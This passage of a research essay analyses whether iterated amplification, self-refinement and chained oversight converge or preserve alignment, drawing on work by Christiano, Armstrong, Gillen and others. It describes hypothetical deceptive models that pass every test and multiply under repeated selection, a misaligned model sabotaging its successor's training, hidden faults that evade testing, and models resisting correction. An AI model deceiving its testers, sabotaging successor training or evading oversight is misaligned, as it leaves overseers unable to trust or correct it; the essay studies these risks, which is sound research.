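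With contraction as well as monotonicity, exact policy iteration stops at an optimal rule if there are finitely many rules. If there are infinitely many, Bertsekas proves that every limit point is optimal, given compactness and continuity conditions like Zangwill's. Small errors can still make the rules oscillate. If each round estimates values to within δ and chooses actions to within ε of the best, the eventual loss is at most (ε + 2αδ)/(1 − α)², where α is the discount factor. If the rules do settle, the bound improves to (ε + 2αδ)/(1 − α). For α = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, these bounds are 1.8 and 0.18.

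We cannot always add a discount to get a contraction, because the discount changes the problem. Bertsekas notes that a discounted rule may keep going round a loop with small penalties to put off a large one that it must eventually incur. In *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016), he instead looks for starting points from which a monotone process reaches the desired solution. In the prize example, these are the estimates of at most 1, much as the iteration in Kleene's theorem starts from silence.

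### When there is no external score

AlphaZero, which learns to imitate its own search, is one of several methods called expert iteration. Christiano and colleagues describe these methods as dynamic programming with neural networks in place of lookup tables. The search optimises an external objective, such as winning the game, but amplification has no such objective.

Developers with a fixed external score can keep that score from falling by rejecting any new network that scores lower than the old one. A win rate against the latest version is not a fixed score, and competing learners can cycle. In amplification, H combines subanswers using value judgements as well as facts. H may still be able to say which of two policies is better, but these comparisons need not come from any score.

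Suppose H compares three transit designs on cost, speed and reliability, and prefers the design that does better on at least two of the three.

| Design | Rank on cost | Rank on speed | Rank on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Design A beats B on cost and reliability, B beats C on cost and speed, and C beats A on speed and reliability. If each round adopts a design that beats the current one, a policy that starts by recommending C switches to B, then to A, then back to C. H judges every step to be an improvement, and each judgement is reasonable on its own. No score V can match all three judgements, because that would require V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(A). Adding up the ranks gives each design 6, so no step improves that score.

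H could require each new policy to beat all the earlier ones, not just the latest. Starting from C, the process then moves to B and stops, because A beats B but loses to C. Similarly, it stops at A if it starts from B, and at C if it starts from A. The process always settles, but the end point depends on the start, and H would always prefer some other policy to the final one.

Cycles can also occur when each judgement follows a consistent ranking, because the ranking can change between rounds. Suppose H asks the current policy which criterion matters most and then adopts the best design by that criterion. Suppose also that B is the fastest design, C is the most reliable and A costs the least. If the policy that recommends A answers "speed", the one that recommends B answers "reliability" and the one that recommends C answers "cost", the recommendation goes from A to B to C and back to A.

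### Vanishing gains in coding agents

Software tests provide an external score, and coding agents already revise their own work against them. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) asked when such revision must level off. Suppose a program's quality lies between 0 and 1, and round t raises its expected quality by at least ηₜ > 0. The ηₜ can sum to at most 1 minus the starting quality, so ηₜ must tend to zero. From a starting quality of 0.4, for example, at most six rounds can each guarantee a gain of 0.1. If every gain exceeded some fixed positive amount, expected quality would eventually pass any ceiling.

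Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues link the ceiling to the set of edits an agent can reach. This set depends on both the model and its scaffold, meaning the tools, tests, prompts and division of tasks around it. In one of their examples, an agent writes a script that isolates tests and reuses it in later rounds. It can then find patches it previously couldn't check, without any retraining of the model. A frozen model may therefore improve again after a plateau. They assume that frozen weights still impose some final ceiling, and advise auditors to watch for changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

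The proof relies only on the upper bound on quality. If quality cannot exceed 1, gains must shrink towards zero even when the set of possible edits grows. A growing set can raise the level at which quality settles or delay the levelling off, but gains of a fixed size can continue forever only if the measure of quality has no upper bound. Keeping the set of edits fixed doesn't by itself make gains vanish, because an edit such as "add a paragraph" can be repeated forever, making the report longer each time.

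Adding agents does not remove the ceiling either. Choosing the best of several agents' answers can only reach the best agent's ceiling. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 workers built from two Claude models, and on 23 of 55 tasks a majority of the workers failed. In every round, all 30 failed at least one of the same tasks. The earlier example of a majority vote among three copies assumed independent errors, but these workers' errors clearly weren't independent.

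The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. Two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, had four rounds to fix each bug, with five runs per task and three kinds of feedback. The table shows the mean gain in the best score so far.

| Model | First to second round | Second to third | Third to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
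| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink as the theorem predicts, but this is weak evidence for any particular explanation. A best score so far cannot fall or exceed 1, so its gains must eventually shrink toward zero whatever the agent does. The averages also include solved tasks, which contribute zero, and the remaining tasks are harder. The program stopped working on tasks once they passed, so nobody knows how later rounds would have affected them.

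An external score can also be wrong. When the researchers ran their scoring program on patches known to be correct, 23 of 50 tasks failed. They repaired two shared faults and rebuilt the set of tasks before the main experiment.

They also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. The median ratio of late to early change was 0.49. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern. Each step changed about 0.86 times as much code as the previous one in the human sessions, and 0.77 times as much in the AI-assisted ones. People also make large changes first and polish later, so the pattern does not establish that the AI agents had exhausted a fixed set of edits.

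A more specific test compared sessions with Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. If a stronger model can reach more good edits, a larger share of the code it writes might be kept, but the share was about the same for both models. Developers chose which model to use and may have given Opus harder work, so Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues leave the cause open. They propose, but did not run, an experiment that uses the same model throughout and adds abilities to the scaffold one at a time, from running tests to writing tools for later rounds. If the share of tasks solvable within many attempts stays the same as the scaffold grows, their hypothesis is wrong.

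### Repairing and damaging answers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, built a loop of amplification and distillation that uses no external score during training. In their method, Test-Time Recursive Self-Improvement, a language model solves a mathematics problem and then solves it again with its previous solution in view. The prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem independently, but no indication of whether the previous solution is right. Repeating this gives a chain of attempts, each based only on the one before. The model then trains on its own refinements, without seeing the correct answers.

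A refinement can do harm as well as good. Let f be the fix rate, the probability that it corrects a wrong answer, and b the break rate, the probability that it spoils a right one. If the accuracy at attempt k is aₖ and the rates are constant, then

aₖ₊₁ = (1 − b)aₖ + f(1 − aₖ).

Setting aₖ₊₁ = aₖ gives the only fixed point, f/(f + b), which Wu and colleagues call the balance point. Each refinement multiplies the distance between the model's accuracy and this point by 1 − f − b. With f = 20 per cent and b = 5 per cent, the balance point is 80 per cent, and refinement moves accuracy towards it from either side. One refinement therefore raises an accuracy of 50 per cent to 57.5 per cent, but lowers an accuracy of 90 per cent to 87.5 per cent.

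Distillation trains the model to produce these refinements on its first attempt. In Wu and colleagues' theory, the teacher is always the frozen original model. It takes a solution by the current model and writes a new one, which the current model then learns to produce without help. In the notation of iterated amplification, the frozen model is H, and it gives a copy of X the same question it has to answer. The questions therefore have no ranks. The process is also not monotone in the order that keeps definite answers, because a refinement may replace one answer with another.

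A contraction argument does apply. H asks exactly one subquestion, so by the earlier bound a round cannot increase total variation distance. If any two starting solutions have some chance of leading to the same solution after some number of rounds, then that many rounds multiply the distance by a factor below 1. The chain then has a single limiting distribution, which it approaches from every starting solution.

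Wu and colleagues proved that after n exact distillations, the model's first attempt has the same distribution as the original model's attempt n + 1. The method also trains refinement, so that one refinement is equivalent to n + 1 original ones. After two distillations, the first attempt matches the original third attempt, and the second matches the original sixth. An additional training target speeds this up. With the weights they used, the first attempt after ten exact distillations matches a mixture of original attempts whose average position is 38.5. Without that target, it would match the original eleventh attempt.

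In exact theory, distillation brings the model sooner to the same limit that the original model would reach by refining its answers forever.

The experiments used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on five sets of competition mathematics problems. The last column gives results for the strongest voting-based comparison method, which trains on majority answers and then takes a majority vote with the same computing budget.

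| Model | First attempt | After ten refinements | First attempt after training | Ten refinements after training | Voting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 34.8% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 50.5% | 44.7% |
| 4B | 55.8% | 64.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% | 65.8% |
| 8B | 60.1% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% | 67.6% |

Training and refinement together raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points on average. The models trained on the same problems they were tested on, but without the answers. When the 4B model trained on one problem set, it also improved on others, by 2.4 to 3.1 points on average.

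In one problem, a stick has one red end, and someone repeatedly picks a piece at random and halves it. The question is how long the piece with the red end will be on average after five cuts. The right answer is 63/256. The most common answer among eleven independent attempts was 1/10, so voting gave the wrong answer. The original model's chain of refinements reached 63/256 at the eleventh attempt, and the trained model's reached it at the second.

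The training does not match the exact theory in detail. After 100 updates, exact distillation would put the first attempt close to the limit, so further refinements would add little. But ten refinements still raised the trained 4B model from 61.9 to 69.6 per cent. In theory, training only the refinement step should leave the first attempt unchanged, yet it raised first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2026, one of the problem sets, from 65.0 to 69.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the two skills sharing parameters and to the difference between real and idealised training.

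### Do the measured rates predict the result?

Wu and colleagues measured fix and break rates for the original 4B model on two problem sets, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. On average, the fix rate was 3.84 per cent, the break rate was 1.96 per cent and the starting accuracy was 53.84 per cent. These rates give a balance point of 3.84/(3.84 + 1.96), or about 66.2 per cent, and each refinement should multiply the distance from it by 0.942. After ten refinements, 55 per cent of the initial distance should remain, so accuracy should be about 59.4 per cent. The observed accuracy was 63.59 per cent, which should take about 26 refinements at these rates.

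They also tried three other prompts, which allow the same calculation.

| What the model sees | Fix rate | Break rate | Predicted after ten refinements | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full previous solution | 3.84% | 1.96% | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| previous final answer only | 7.01% | 3.95% | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| full solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 2.12% | 1.24% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
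| solution to an unrelated problem | 14.43% | 13.80% | 51.2% | 50.6% |

The predictions are within about 1.5 points where the rates are high, but about four points too low where the rates are low. This shortfall is probably too large to explain just by the easiest mistakes being repaired first, which would make early refinements achieve more than later ones. The published rates pool all the steps of a chain. If they were calculated by dividing all repairs by all wrong answers, and all damage by all right answers, they limit the total gain regardless of when the repairs happen. At the starting accuracy, one refinement with the full solution adds 0.0384 × 46.16 − 0.0196 × 53.84, or about 0.72 points. The gain is smaller at any higher accuracy, so ten refinements can add at most 7.2 points, but the observed gain was 9.75.

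This limit is less strict for figures averaged over two problem sets. Starting accuracy was 65.0 per cent on one set and 42.7 per cent on the other, and the rates probably differed too, so the averages need not follow the formula exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a balance point for each set and then average the two, which gives 65.42 per cent instead of 66.2. The rates also come from a separate batch of runs, which may have behaved differently from those that produced the accuracy figures.

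The balance points fit the results better. For all four prompts, accuracy after ten refinements was within 1.83 points of the published balance point. The model therefore seems to describe roughly where the process was heading, but not how quickly it got there.

The trained 4B model scored 67.4 per cent on the same two sets after ten refinements, two percentage points above the original model's balance point, which exact distillation could not exceed. But the AIME set has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer there would account for most of the difference, so this is little evidence that training raised the balance point.

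The balance point depends on how often refinement repairs wrong answers and breaks right ones, and it reaches 100 per cent only if the break rate is zero. Refinement can also lower accuracy on some questions while raising the average. Suppose that on one question the model repairs a wrong answer 2 per cent of the time and breaks a right one 6 per cent of the time. Accuracy on that question tends to 25 per cent, whatever its starting value. A model that starts at 90 per cent falls to 84.8 per cent after one refinement, and after exact distillation its first attempt is also right 84.8 per cent of the time.

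Refinement did correct some widespread errors. On six of the AIME problems, the original 4B model's most common answer among 64 attempts was wrong. Training raised the share of right answers on these problems from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent, and the most common answer became right on two of the six.

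## Does a property kept in every round hold in the limit?

A loop that raises average accuracy may still make particular answers worse, as some of Wu and colleagues' refinements did. For safety, developers want a stronger guarantee, for example that no model in the sequence will ever help somebody build a weapon. Mathematical induction could provide one. If X₀ has a property and every round preserves it, then every later policy has it too. This argument doesn't require a measure of distance between policies.

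*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, gives two conditions for keeping a model aligned in every round, where "aligned" means acting in the overseer's interests. Distillation must turn an aligned teacher into a fast model that behaves as the teacher would have, without adding new goals or losing anything the teacher values. Amplification must let H combine many copies of an aligned model without the result becoming misaligned. Cotra calls these conditions probably necessary but not sufficient, and notes that meeting them requires abilities nobody has yet.

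### Good behaviour and lack of power

Stuart Armstrong objected in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that alignment usually depends on circumstances. A spam filter is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Armstrong accepted that a round could probably preserve good behaviour on the old tasks with the old options. But each new model gets more tasks and options, which the induction must also cover.

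Suppose a model's power starts at 1 and doubles every round, and the model behaves well only while its power is below 1,000. The first ten models, X₀ to X₉, have powers from 1 to 512, and all behave well. X₁₀ has power 1,024 and does not behave well, so the inductive step fails from X₉ to X₁₀.

Christiano later told Armstrong that the intended property was stronger. Under it, an aligned model takes no unaligned actions and also assesses its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to assess the next model, and so on.

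This definition refers to itself. It corresponds to an operation that takes a set S of policies and returns every policy X that behaves acceptably and whose successor F(X) is in S. The operation is monotone in S, so by Tarski's theorem it has a least and a greatest fixed point. The least is the empty set, and the greatest is the set of policies that behave acceptably now and after any number of further rounds. Induction works for the greatest fixed point only because membership already means that every later round is acceptable. A useful proof needs a smaller set that policies stay in after each round, and whose members someone can recognise without running all the rounds. In the example, the set of policies that behave well at every level of power would suffice if someone could check membership.

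Armstrong expected any proposed definition of alignment to end in one of four ways:

- A round does not preserve it.
- A round preserves it, but only because it already contains a full account of what people value, so the induction adds nothing.
- A round preserves it and the induction does real work, but the property is too narrow to make a system safe.
- The induction does real work and the result is safe, but only one or two rounds are needed.

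Armstrong thought the first three were more likely. The fourth would apply if a few somewhat smarter systems, under tight restrictions, could solve the specific problems blocking a safe design.

A commenter, eric_langlois, made a similar point in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano's request for evidence that the approach was doomed. Langlois argued that if the limiting model is aligned with H, every earlier model must already contain H's values in some form, and asked why developers shouldn't train a model on those values directly. One reply was that early models need only a disposition to help people and leave them in control, and that a later, more capable model can then learn H's values. Langlois answered that the same argument applies to the disposition. A further reply conceded that developers could skip amplification if they could train a powerful aligned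 model without the stronger aligned teacher that amplification is meant to supply.

### Can anyone check the induction step?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats a round as a computable rule that turns one program into the next. Its main theorem is that if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some further conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a round leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Adding an AI supervisor, and another to check it, does not help, because a supervisor that can audit any program is itself a program of the same general kind.

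Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next round. This does not follow in general, and it fails in the paper's own example. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and a round makes it give no output for any input except 0. A round therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct for all of them. The only difficulty is finding out whether the program is safe now. The conclusion does hold under other rules, for instance if the next version is unsafe exactly when a computation stored in the current version eventually halts.

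Developers also choose the rule, so they could end every round with a filter that replaces any answer on a fixed forbidden list with "?". They would then know that every later policy avoids those answers, without having to predict what else changes. But such a list would cover few of the answers people worry about.

### From every round to the limit

Induction shows only that X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on have a property, and the limit may be none of these. A property is called admissible if the limit of a sequence has it whenever every policy in the sequence does. Scott induction, named after the logician Dana Scott, uses admissibility to prove that the least fixed point has a property. Suppose that F is monotone and continuous, that the silent policy ⊥ has the property, that a round preserves it, and that it is admissible. By induction, every policy in the sequence ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), ... has the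 property. By Kleene's theorem, the least upper bound of this sequence is the least fixed point, so by admissibility the least fixed point has the property too.

"Never gives a forbidden answer" is admissible if each answer eventually stops changing. The limit's answer to any question is then one that some round gave, and no round gave a forbidden answer. The same reasoning covers every property whose violations always show up in finitely many answers, such as "never contradicts itself". If two of the limit's answers contradicted each other, some round would already have given both.

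The property "some question remains unanswered" can hold in every round but fail in the limit. Suppose we extend the permutation task to any number of applications of σ. After n rounds, the policy still answers "?" to every question with 2ⁿ⁺¹ or more applications, so infinitely many questions remain unanswered, but the limit answers every question.

That is welcome in the permutation task, but a safety guarantee can have the same form. Suppose a company ranks its decisions by importance, with no top level, and each round the model takes over the least important class that people still handle. After any number of rounds, people still make all the decisions above some level, but in the limit they make none. Induction would prove that "people keep some of the decisions" is true in every round, but the proof doesn't extend to the limit. "People keep all decisions about shutting the model down"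 is admissible, because a single such decision by the model would reveal a violation.

If the chance of a forbidden answer is at most 1 per cent in every round, it is also at most 1 per cent in the limit. It may equal 1 per cent in the limit even if it is below 1 per cent in every round, because it can rise towards 1 per cent from round to round.

A property that holds in the limit can also fail in every round. After every round, some office in the earlier row falsely reports a closure, but in the limit none does.

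### When a round sometimes fails

Real training will not preserve a property with certainty. If each round preserves it with probability 99.9 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it survives 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, makes the same calculation for AI systems that build their successors and gets about 95 per cent after 50 generations and roughly 60 per cent after 500.

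Any constant failure rate, however small, makes eventual failure certain. For the property to survive forever with positive probability, the failure probabilities δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, ... must have a finite sum. It is not enough for them to approach zero:

| Failure probability in each round | Chance of surviving N rounds | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000, 1/1000, 1/1000, ... | 0.999ᴺ | 0 |
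| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 1/(N + 1) | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | (N + 2)/(2N + 2) | 1/2 |

Since 1 − δ is at most e^(−δ), the chance of surviving N rounds is at most e^(−(δ₁ + ... + δ_N)), which tends to zero as N grows if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the failure probabilities from some round onwards add up to less than 1/2, so the chance of any failure from that round on is below 1/2. The earlier rounds multiply the chance of survival by finitely many factors, all positive provided failure is not certain in any round, so the chance of surviving every round is positive.

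These figures are pessimistic because they assume that rounds fail independently and that failure is permanent. If the rounds share a cause of failure, they may all keep the property or all lose it. For example, if a training method has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flawed and otherwise always works, the property survives 1,000 rounds with probability 99.9 per cent. Rounds may also repair earlier failures. If each round has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the property when it holds and a 1 per cent chance of restoring it when it doesn't, the formula for fix and break rates gives a long-run share of 1/(1 + 0.1), so the property holds in about 91 per cent of rounds. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model does in the other 9 per cent.

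Developers could make failures rarer over time by checking each change more strictly. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied whether a system checked this way can keep improving. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change to a model. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change should have a finite sum, while the probabilities of accepting a safe one should have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. If the gate classifies changes, and safe and unsafe changes overlap on whatever it measures, it cannot meet both requirements when the probability of accepting an unsafe change shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p above 1. This result also requires a condition on how much safe and unsafe changes differ. Both requirements can be met in some cases where the risk shrinks more slowly but still has a finite sum.

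One of the paper's figures shows how many safe changes a gate rejects when it limits total risk. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. To keep the total risk over a million steps to 1, the gate can accept only one unsafe change in a million, so its threshold must be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. That is 3.75 above the average safe change, so the gate accepts only about 87 safe changes in a million.

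A gate that requires a proof of safety can escape this trade-off. Suppose a change of size s alters the model's behaviour by at most Ls, and the current behaviour is at distance m from anything unsafe. Then every change smaller than m/L is safe. Scrivens tested such a gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It accepted 35 per cent of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but the guarantee relied on an estimate of L. If the permitted region is fixed, the model stays inside it in every round but can improve only within it, and moving the region requires a new proof.

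Requiring a finite sum may also be stricter than necessary. Scrivens measures risk only among unsafe proposals, so the total risk could stay finite under a weaker gate if the model proposed unsafe changes less and less often.

### Voting against errors

Amplification itself can multiply errors, as when ten copies turned a 1 per cent difference into nearly 10 per cent. Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several copies that are probably trustworthy into a group that is more likely to be trustworthy. If three independent voters are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6 per cent. If three such groups each cast one vote, the majority of the groups is right 97 per cent of the time.

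In general, a majority of three turns an error rate ε into about 3ε². If amplification first multiplies the error rate by ten, a full round turns ε into about 300ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/300. Starting from 0.1 per cent, the error rate falls to about 0.03 per cent and then to 0.003 per cent. These rates have a finite sum, so the process could survive forever with positive probability. Starting from 0.5 per cent, the rate rises to about 0.7, then 1.5, then 6 per cent.

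The rates shrink like this only if the vote itself is reliable. As Evans and Schulman (2003) recount, John von Neumann noticed this problem in machines built from faulty parts. If the part that takes the majority gives the wrong output at least one time in six, voting cannot reduce any error rate below one half. Voting does help if that part fails only 1 per cent of the time, but the final error rate can never fall below 1 per cent. A fixed amount of new error in every distillation also keeps the error rate from falling below a fixed level, so the failure probabilities sum to infinity.

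Shared errors are a more serious limit. Suppose every copy gets the same one in ten questions wrong, and is independently right 88.9 per cent of the time on the rest, so that its overall accuracy is still 80 per cent. A majority vote of three copies is then right 86.9 per cent of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise accuracy above 90 per cent. If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting does not improve accuracy at all. On questions that each copy usually gets wrong, voting lowers accuracy, as in the earlier example of a majority of three.

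Christiano makes the same distinction. His example in *universality and security amplification* is a person who is "struck by an irresistible urge to watch the world burn" on one day in a million. A large group of copies is very unlikely to contain two in that state at once. But some situations could affect every copy alike, and voting doesn't protect against them. Security amplification is the separate task of making such situations rarer, for instance by showing each copy only a small piece of the input.

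Langlois won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for arguing that this is harder than it looks. A tree of copies that can answer general questions can probably also carry out any computation that its input describes. An attacker could then encode harmful instructions in the input, even if no single copy sees enough to be corrupted. Another commenter, William Saunders, added that copies that see little may also be worse at noticing the attack.

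### Does corrigibility draw policies in?

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that small errors need not accumulate. A corrigible system, in Christiano's broad sense, helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted preference would persist. A corrigible agent instead wants successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, it knows that the overseer would want its understanding to improve. Christiano compared such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, where they may fall off at any moment.

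The claim goes beyond induction. Suppose one number describes how far a policy is from full corrigibility, and a policy that reaches 1 resists correction. Consider three possible effects of a round:

| Effect of a round on the deviation | Starting at 0.1, no new errors | Starting at 0, new error of 0.01 each round |
|---|---|---|
| halves it | about 0.0001 after ten rounds | stays below 0.02 |
| leaves it alone | stays at 0.1 | reaches 1 in round 100 |
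| doubles it | passes 1 in round 4 | passes 1 in round 7 |

Without errors, all three rules keep a fully corrigible policy fully corrigible, so the induction works equally well for each. Only the halving rule moves nearby policies closer to full corrigibility, and Banach's theorem gives the bound of 0.02 for c = 1/2.

We need no notion of closeness to say that rounds never leave a set, but to say that the set attracts nearby policies, we have to state which policies are nearby. We can do this without a metric by specifying, for each policy, which sets count as surrounding it. But if we treat every policy as isolated from all others, the only policies near a set are its own members, so any set that rounds never leave trivially attracts its neighbours. For the basin to be broad in a useful sense, it must contain the policies that real training errors produce.

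An attracting set also does not require a limit, since policies inside it may drift or cycle as long as they remain corrigible. Christiano expected the values of amplified systems to drift, and hoped that the systems would notice and manage the drift. A failure is then a separate event large enough to push a policy out of the basin, and the earlier condition on failure probabilities applies.

Christiano called the argument "not at all formal" and granted that some small changes to a mind would surely destroy its corrigibility. The task is to design training that makes such changes unlikely. The 2018 prize announcement lists further doubts: corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn or less robust than hoped, or amplification may fail to preserve it.

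Armstrong replied in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out what people value, especially when a system makes powerful, long-term decisions. If an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant conversation, a ban on crude manipulation would do little to constrain it. Christiano answered that people can object in advance. If asked, most would say they don't want an AI to change their values without their knowledge, even through a pleasant conversation.

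### Faults that testing does not reveal

Jeremy Gillen's essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that developers will fix the faults they can see. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders soon find and fix the leaks through lake tests, but the rest of the work depends on understanding how the ocean differs from the lake, which they can't learn from more lake tests. For AI, the storm corresponds to the state of a system that has already run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its goals.

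We can express this by splitting the deviation into a visible part and a hidden part. Each round halves only the visible part, and training adds 0.01 to both. The visible part never exceeds 0.02, so every test result looks reassuring, while the hidden part reaches 1 in round 100. Training may also move deviation from the visible part to the hidden one, because adding examples of a fault to the training data can teach a model to pass the test without removing the fault's cause.

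A corrigible AI could help look for hidden faults, but Gillen argues that it would mostly be guessing about its own future behaviour, as the developers are. Going through the changes slowly and testing throughout would not help much either, because a capable AI that discovers it no longer wants correction can still pass a test it recognises. Gillen considers this route almost certain to fail. The estimate comes from imagining possible designs and their faults, which Gillen admits can be biased in either direction.

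Armstrong described how repeated testing can increase the share of deceptive models. Suppose that one candidate model in a hundred is a deceiver that passes every test, while honest candidates fail half the time because of harmless flaws. If developers copy the models that pass and test again, the odds of picking a deceiver double each round. After seven rounds the odds are 128 to 99, so more than half of the surviving candidates are deceivers.

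### One generation aligns the next

In 2025 and 2026, researchers debated the induction as it applies to real models. Supporters argue that current models are fairly well aligned and that each is only a little smarter than the last. They add that a new model is weaker than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor can help instil good values early, and that developers have been able to notice failures and learn from them. Anthropic's automated researchers, which reduced ten alignment failures, are evidence for this view, but their task was chosen partly because public tests already exist for failures such as deception. Anthropic contrasts these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report.

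The main worry on the other side is that a misaligned model could sabotage the process by helping to train a successor that shares its goals, even if it couldn't seize power itself. The induction would then preserve misalignment. A researcher at Anthropic also argued that the gap between successive models is growing, because progress is exponential, and that the company still relies heavily on people to catch alignment problems. Others replied that whether the gap is growing depends on the scale used to measure it. If the length of task that models can complete doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises by equal steps. Chess-style ratings of models have also risen roughly in a straight line.

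*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses such ratings, called Elo scores, to study how many steps a chain of overseers should have. Trusted weak models oversee a somewhat stronger model, which then oversees a still stronger one, and the chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point lead over a model of equal ability, each extra point of ability in the model reduces that lead by one, and the chain must cover an 800-point gap in ability.

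| Steps | Gap per step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | 160 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are slightly better than five. Beyond four, the smaller gaps between overseer and model no longer make up for the additional chances to fail. Even an overseer who faces a model of equal ability loses one time in eleven, so the chance of success tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

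A round may also change the procedure for later rounds. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "recursive development" for cases where a system modifies how it generates, evaluates or admits future updates. The map F then differs from round to round, and a proof that the original F preserves alignment no longer applies. To restore the induction, the property has to cover the training procedure as well as the model.

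### Stopping after a few rounds

Nobody will run infinitely many rounds, and Armstrong suggested a more modest use of amplification that might stop at A[10], the model after ten rounds. People would make those rounds safe with methods that need not work for later ones, then use the improved model to work on alignment itself. If a property has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each round, it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving all ten. At 99 per cent per round, the chance is about 90 per cent. Properties that fail only in the limit are not a concern if amplification stops this early. In the company that hands over one class of decisions per round, people would still make all but the ten least important kinds of decision.

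Armstrong's first objection still applies if the process is stopped early. In the example where power doubles, X₉ is safe and X₁₀ is not, and nobody could tell from the good behaviour of the first ten models where to stop. *SAHOO* (2026), a set of safeguards for self-improving systems, includes a rule that halts the process as soon as a cycle violates several critical constraints. Such a rule can limit the damage from a visible failure, but only after the failure has happened.

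The limit also helps us judge how much the result of those few rounds depends on the starting model, X₀. If all starting models converge quickly to the same limit, a few rounds may remove most of X₀'s faults. Otherwise, ten rounds may preserve those faults in a far more capable system.

People may also find it hard to stop amplifying. A commenter on Christiano's prize worried that without a theory showing that amplification stays aligned indefinitely, it could become "a risky yet extremely tempting piece of technology to deploy". Policymakers facing a war or strong economic competition might dismiss the remaining problems as esoteric. A company that stops after ten rounds but uses the tenth model to help oversee its next project has in effect begun an eleventh round.

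## Can oversight by arguing or persuasive models cycle, or settle on a wrong answer?

In iterated amplification, the overseer consults copies of a single policy. Other oversight proposals add a second model that tries to change the overseer's mind, in the hope that an opinion that survives every challenge is sound. Each model's training then depends on what the other currently does, so the process can cycle in new ways.

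### A market in the overseer's opinion

Hubinger proposed such a scheme in *AI safety via market making* (2020). For a yes-or-no question, one model, the predictor, estimates the probability that H will end up answering "yes". A second model, the adversary, writes arguments. One run has four steps:

1. The predictor gives its estimate, based on the question and the arguments so far.
2. The adversary writes the argument that will move this estimate the most, in either direction.
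3. The two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing.
4. H considers all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Training rewards the predictor for estimates close to H's final probability, and it rewards the adversary for how far each argument moves the next estimate. After training, the developers deploy the predictor and discard the adversary.

For example, the predictor might start with an estimate of 0.9 for the claim that a bridge is safe. The adversary mentions a crack, and the estimate falls to 0.3. The adversary then mentions that engineers repaired the crack, and the estimate rises to 0.8. If no further argument changes the estimate, the run ends. Over many runs, the predictor should learn to answer 0.8 before hearing any arguments.

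Hubinger compares the estimate to a price in a prediction market. A trader who could still change the probability of an event could profit by betting first and then acting, so a stable price suggests that no such action remains. Likewise, a stable estimate should represent what H would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

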